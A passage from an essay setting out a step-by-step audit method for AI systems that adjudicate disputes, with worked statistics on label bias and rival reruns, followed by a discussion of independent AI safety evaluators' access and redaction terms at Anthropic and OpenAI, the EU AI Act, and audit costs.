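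This check takes minutes and exposes any change made after the first official score, such as a switch from the average to the median. But an operator could publish a fingerprint for each of 20 configurations and later open only the one in which A won. The auditor should therefore keep a numbered list of fingerprints for each dispute and require the operator to open all of them.

The operator can fingerprint an open-weight model's file, so a critic can use exactly the same judge years later. If the model runs on a company's servers, the archive can contain only its name, and the company may update or withdraw the model behind that name.

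### 4. Test the judge on known answers and planted flaws

Before the pipeline scores the real dispute, it should score other disputes whose answers both sides accept. Famous disputes are a poor test because their answers appear many times in the training data. A model can conclude that the continents move, for example, without weighing any evidence. Better tests use results published after the model's training ended, or simulated data, since the tester knows which theory generated them. The test also needs a fairly large number of disputes, because if a judge gets 16 out of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%.

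Planted arguments test whether the judge is more lenient towards one side. The tester writes arguments with a definite flaw, such as a percentage that the cited study doesn't support, and adds matching versions to A's case and B's case. A fair judge should deduct about the same from each. If the judge deducts 1.5 points from B on average and only 0.6 from A, it gives A a 0.9-point advantage when both sides argue badly.

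Writing good test cases could take a specialist a week or two. An operator who wrote all of them could make the flaws so crude that any model would pass, so the rival should write half and keep them secret until the fingerprint is public. Both sides also need to agree on a pass mark beforehand, or the operator can report a poor result as a "limitation" and carry on.

### 5. Hide the labels, then swap them

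The operator removes names, employers and journal titles from the documents. Models can often still recognise an author or a side from the text, so the auditor also measures how much the visible labels matter by swapping them without changing the content.

Suppose each comparison shows the judge one text that argues for A and one that argues for B. With the correct labels, the text labelled A wins 64% of comparisons. With the labels swapped, the text labelled A contains B's argument, and it wins 44%. Let $c$ be the number of percentage points that A's content adds to an even 50%, and let $l$ be the number that the label "A" adds:

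$$50 + c + l = 64$$

$$50 - c + l = 44$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a content effect $c$ of 10 points, and adding them gives a label effect $l$ of 4 points. Without labels, A's argument should win 60% to 40%, a lead of 20 points. The correct labels increase the lead to 28 points, or 64% to 36%.

With 400 independent comparisons in each arm of the test, the standard error of the label effect is

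$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{400} + \frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{400}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.6 to 7.4 points. The label probably matters, but its effect could be trivial or almost twice the estimate.

The comparisons need to be independent. An operator might reach 400 by showing the judge 40 pairs of texts ten times each. If repeated results for the same pair correlate at 0.5, the 400 comparisons count as only about 73 independent ones, and the standard error rises to about 4 points, as large as the effect itself.

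The auditor should add a third arm with no labels. If A's argument doesn't win about 60% of the unlabelled comparisons, the effects of the label and the content aren't simply additive. The label "a person from China" had this kind of non-additive effect on DeepSeek.

All this takes little work, since the comparisons are short and a program can swap the labels. But the program can miss clues to authorship. If it changes the name in the heading and leaves "our earlier work on predictive routing" in the text, the operator can report a label effect near zero even though the judge could still identify who wrote what.

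### 6. Vary the models, prompts and weights

Next, the audit runs the pipeline under many reasonable settings to test whether the verdict depends on one of them. Five models, four prompts and three sets of weights give 60 results. The code can apply new weights to existing marks, so only the 20 combinations of model and prompt need new model calls. For 31 papers with five repeats each, that is 3,100 calls, or $310 if each call costs ten cents.

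The operator should report A's lead in each of the 60 results. If A wins in 57, the verdict probably doesn't depend on a lucky choice of model or prompt, but if A wins in only 33, it probably does. The share of wins is not the probability that A is true, because all 60 results come from the same documents and criteria, and ten more prompts from A's supporters would change the count.

An operator can make a verdict look more robust than it is by testing it with four prompts that differ only by a few synonyms, on five models that all learned from the same larger one. To prevent this, the audit has the rival nominate half of the models, prompts and weights.

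### 7. Give the rival an equal budget to rerun everything

The rival now builds the configuration that seems fairest to someone who believes B, and runs it on the same dispute. The operator effect is the difference in A's lead over B between the two configurations:

$$E = L_{\text{operator}} - L_{\text{rival}}$$

Here $L$ is A's average score minus B's. In the earlier example with marks for breadth and precision, $L$ was 0.9 under the operator's weights and −1.9 under the reversed weights, so the operator effect would be 2.8 points on a ten-point scale.

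Each side needs enough runs to tell this difference from chance. If A's lead varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, and each side does 20 runs, the standard error of $E$ is about 0.32, so an operator effect of 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

Exchanging one part at a time shows where the effect comes from. Suppose the two sides chose different rubrics and different documents, and A's lead came out like this:

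| | Operator's documents | Rival's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's rubric | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Rival's rubric | +0.5 | −0.9 |

The operator effect is 2.4. Switching to the rival's rubric makes A lose 1.0 with the operator's documents and 2.0 with the rival's, an average of 1.5. Switching to the rival's documents makes A lose 0.4 with the operator's rubric and 1.4 with the rival's, an average of 0.9. The averages add up to 2.4, and the rubric should be examined first because it accounts for the larger share.

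A large $E$ doesn't show which side is biased. The rival also has a stake, and could make an honest operator look bad by submitting an absurd rubric. The rival's configuration therefore needs its own fingerprint and has to pass the same test on known answers. $E$ can also be large when both configurations pick the same winner. If A leads by 3.0 under the operator's configuration and by 0.5 under the rival's, A wins under both, but the size of the win is in doubt.

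This step roughly doubles the cost, and the budget has to cover people's time as well as computing. If an operator has spent six months tuning a pipeline and gives the rival free model access and the data three days before publication, the rival hasn't had an equal chance.

### 8. Publish every run

Finally, the operator publishes all outputs from both sides, including failed and interrupted runs, with the reason for each repeat. This exposes an operator who stopped running the case as soon as A won. Storing the outputs is cheap, but removing personal details from case files may be expensive.

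The auditor can check for unpublished runs by comparing the number published with the model supplier's bills. An operator could hide runs by using a second account, but would then be lying to the auditor rather than just leaving something out. A less risky way to hide them is to publish thousands of unlabelled files that nobody can follow. The release should therefore include a table listing each run's date, fingerprint and result.

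### Who controls the redactions

Some adjudicators use material that nobody should publish, such as bank details or a confidential source's name, so someone has to decide what readers may see. AI companies faced this problem in late 2026, when they let outside evaluators examine the safety of their models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's and publish its risk assessments. It also set a standard of independence under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic can't veto the reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require redactions of some sensitive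 findings.

Those redactions were extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers about the removals, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

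OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for further access. It pays Transluce only for the cost of computing and workspace.

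Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its working conditions publicly as essential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms in more detail. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused.

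| Evaluator | Size of the work | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can still tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Eleven weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions |
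| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six staff | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions limit the conclusions |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the OpenAI terms were too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that evaluators couldn't read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

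An audit of an adjudicator should copy three of these terms. The operator may redact confidential material but never an unfavourable result, the auditor may list every request the operator refused, and someone other than the operator receives the full version. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation. That is better than no one receiving them, but the committee is still part of the organisation under review. An outside body may have to ask for the unredacted findings. On 4 December 2026, a House of Commons committee requested METR's unredacted report in confidence, after Anthropic had declined to share it. In the committee's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) argues that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the evidence but doesn't rule out showing it to a parliamentary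 committee.

The auditor should also state how much the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. The October assessment said the opposite. Both had redactions, and without those statements readers couldn't have known which one they had to take more on trust. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also assessed the redactions themselves, including their scope and whether it agreed with the company's reasons for them.

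Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. That is sensible for a security hole, which attackers could use, but it would do harm in an adjudication. An operator with the same right could revise the rubric after an unwelcome verdict and publish only the new verdict, so the first verdict has to stay on the record.

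Operators also have less reason for secrecy than AI developers, because a rubric for comparing two theories of the brain won't help anyone build a more powerful model. A company that sells verdicts may regard its prompts as trade secrets, but the people affected by a verdict have a stronger claim to see how the company reached it.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies some AI adjudicators as "high-risk" systems. The category covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also covers AI intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, though the Act's preamble limits this to proceedings with legal effects for the parties. According to the preamble, AI may support a judge's decision, but a human must make the final decision.

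On that reading, Objection's tribunal could fall into the category when both sides had agreed to binding arbitration, but probably not when it published a verdict about a journalist who had ignored it. A pipeline that scores scientific theories isn't resolving a legal dispute, and the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

Makers of high-risk systems must test their accuracy, document how they work, keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. They kept the earlier date for a narrower rule, under which anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

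The logs and documents would make this audit much easier. But for dispute resolution, the maker checks its own compliance without an outside body, and the Act doesn't give the losing side a budget to rerun the system. An operator could write a rubric that favours A and still meet every duty.

### A light version and a full one

Researchers can dispute a misleading preprint that scores two theories, but a benefits claimant or a sacked employee may have no chance to dispute a ruling. An adjudicator that affects people therefore needs safeguards beyond its operator's goodwill.

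| Step | Research preprint | Decisions that affect people |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A paragraph naming the authors' relevant papers and expected result | Signed statements from the operator, rival, auditor and funders |
| Approval | Two critics get two weeks to comment | Representatives of both sides approve the rubric |
| Fingerprint | One, in a public repository | One for every version, on the auditor's list |
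| Known answers | Ten factual questions about the papers | At least 100 past cases, half of them chosen by the rival |
| Label swap | 100 comparisons in each arm | 1,200 comparisons in each arm |
| Settings | Three models, two prompts and three sets of weights | A larger set, half of it nominated by the rival |
| Rerun | All files and an open invitation | A funded rerun before any verdict takes effect |
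| Runs | All outputs online | All outputs, with a full copy for a court or regulator |

The light version would take a few days of work plus the wait for comments. Its factual questions can be very simple. For the predictive coding pipeline, one could have been whether a 1982 paper on the retina contains results from a test that dates from 2009. A judge that answers yes, or gives the paper a score when it should return a null, needs fixing before it is used to evaluate theories. With 100 comparisons in each arm, the label swap has a standard error of about 3.5 points and can detect only large effects. Increasing the number to 1,200 per arm reduces the error to one point.

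In the full audit, the operator repeats the tests whenever the model changes, because a new version can decide the same cases differently, as Claude's did with Lemon's customer complaints. People also need a way to appeal to a human with the time and authority to overturn the verdict, because an audit can find a slant across many cases and still miss a mistake in one.

### Cost, partial auditors and biased rubrics

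A thorough audit is expensive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work at Anthropic included about 15 interviews and internal data. It took 2.5 full-time staff eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's labour. That is too much to spend on a disputed $60 card charge, but a company that uses one pipeline for all its complaints needs to audit only the pipeline. A $50,000 audit spread over 20,000 complaints costs $2.50 per complaint. Even the cheapest step, asking staff to comment on the question put to the AI, might have produced a definition of DEI when the US government used ChatGPT to help cancel over $100 million in humanities grants.

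A small research group with no budget for a rival will find the cost harder to justify. It can still release its files and report that nobody with the opposite view has rerun them. Readers should then treat the verdict as one side's estimate.

Auditors can also have conflicts of interest. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit. He adds that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has there.

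METR has nevertheless disagreed with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is evidence that METR doesn't just tell the company what it wants to hear. The problem of authority remains, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back always has some reason to soften its criticism.

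The audit proposed here depends less on the auditor's integrity, because a rival with a motive to find bias does the searching. The auditor checks fingerprints, counts runs and keeps the confidential files. This safeguard fails if the operator and the rival share an interest. Supporters of two established theories might agree on a rubric that makes a newer theory look bad, and the audit would report a small operator effect. A third party with a different theory should therefore be able to submit a configuration too.

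Another worry is that auditing is premature when nobody has agreed on what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this argument about AI safety, where companies rarely make cleanly verifiable claims and there are no settled methods for measuring the most serious risks. Adjudicators are easier to audit, because outsiders can repeat the whole process and the verdict is usually a number. But the operator has to commit to a claim specific enough for a rival to disprove, such as "A leads B by at least 0.5 points under both sides' rubrics" rather than "A is better supported."

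No rubric is neutral, since no auditor can determine how much simplicity should count in a theory's favour. An audit can still do more than replace one bias with another, because it reports how the verdict changes across defensible rubrics. If theory A wins under a rubric written by theory B's supporters, they will find it hard to blame the rubric. If each theory wins only under its own side's rubric, the operator should publish both results and declare no winner, because the two sides disagree about what makes a theory good and more runs of the pipeline can't settle that.
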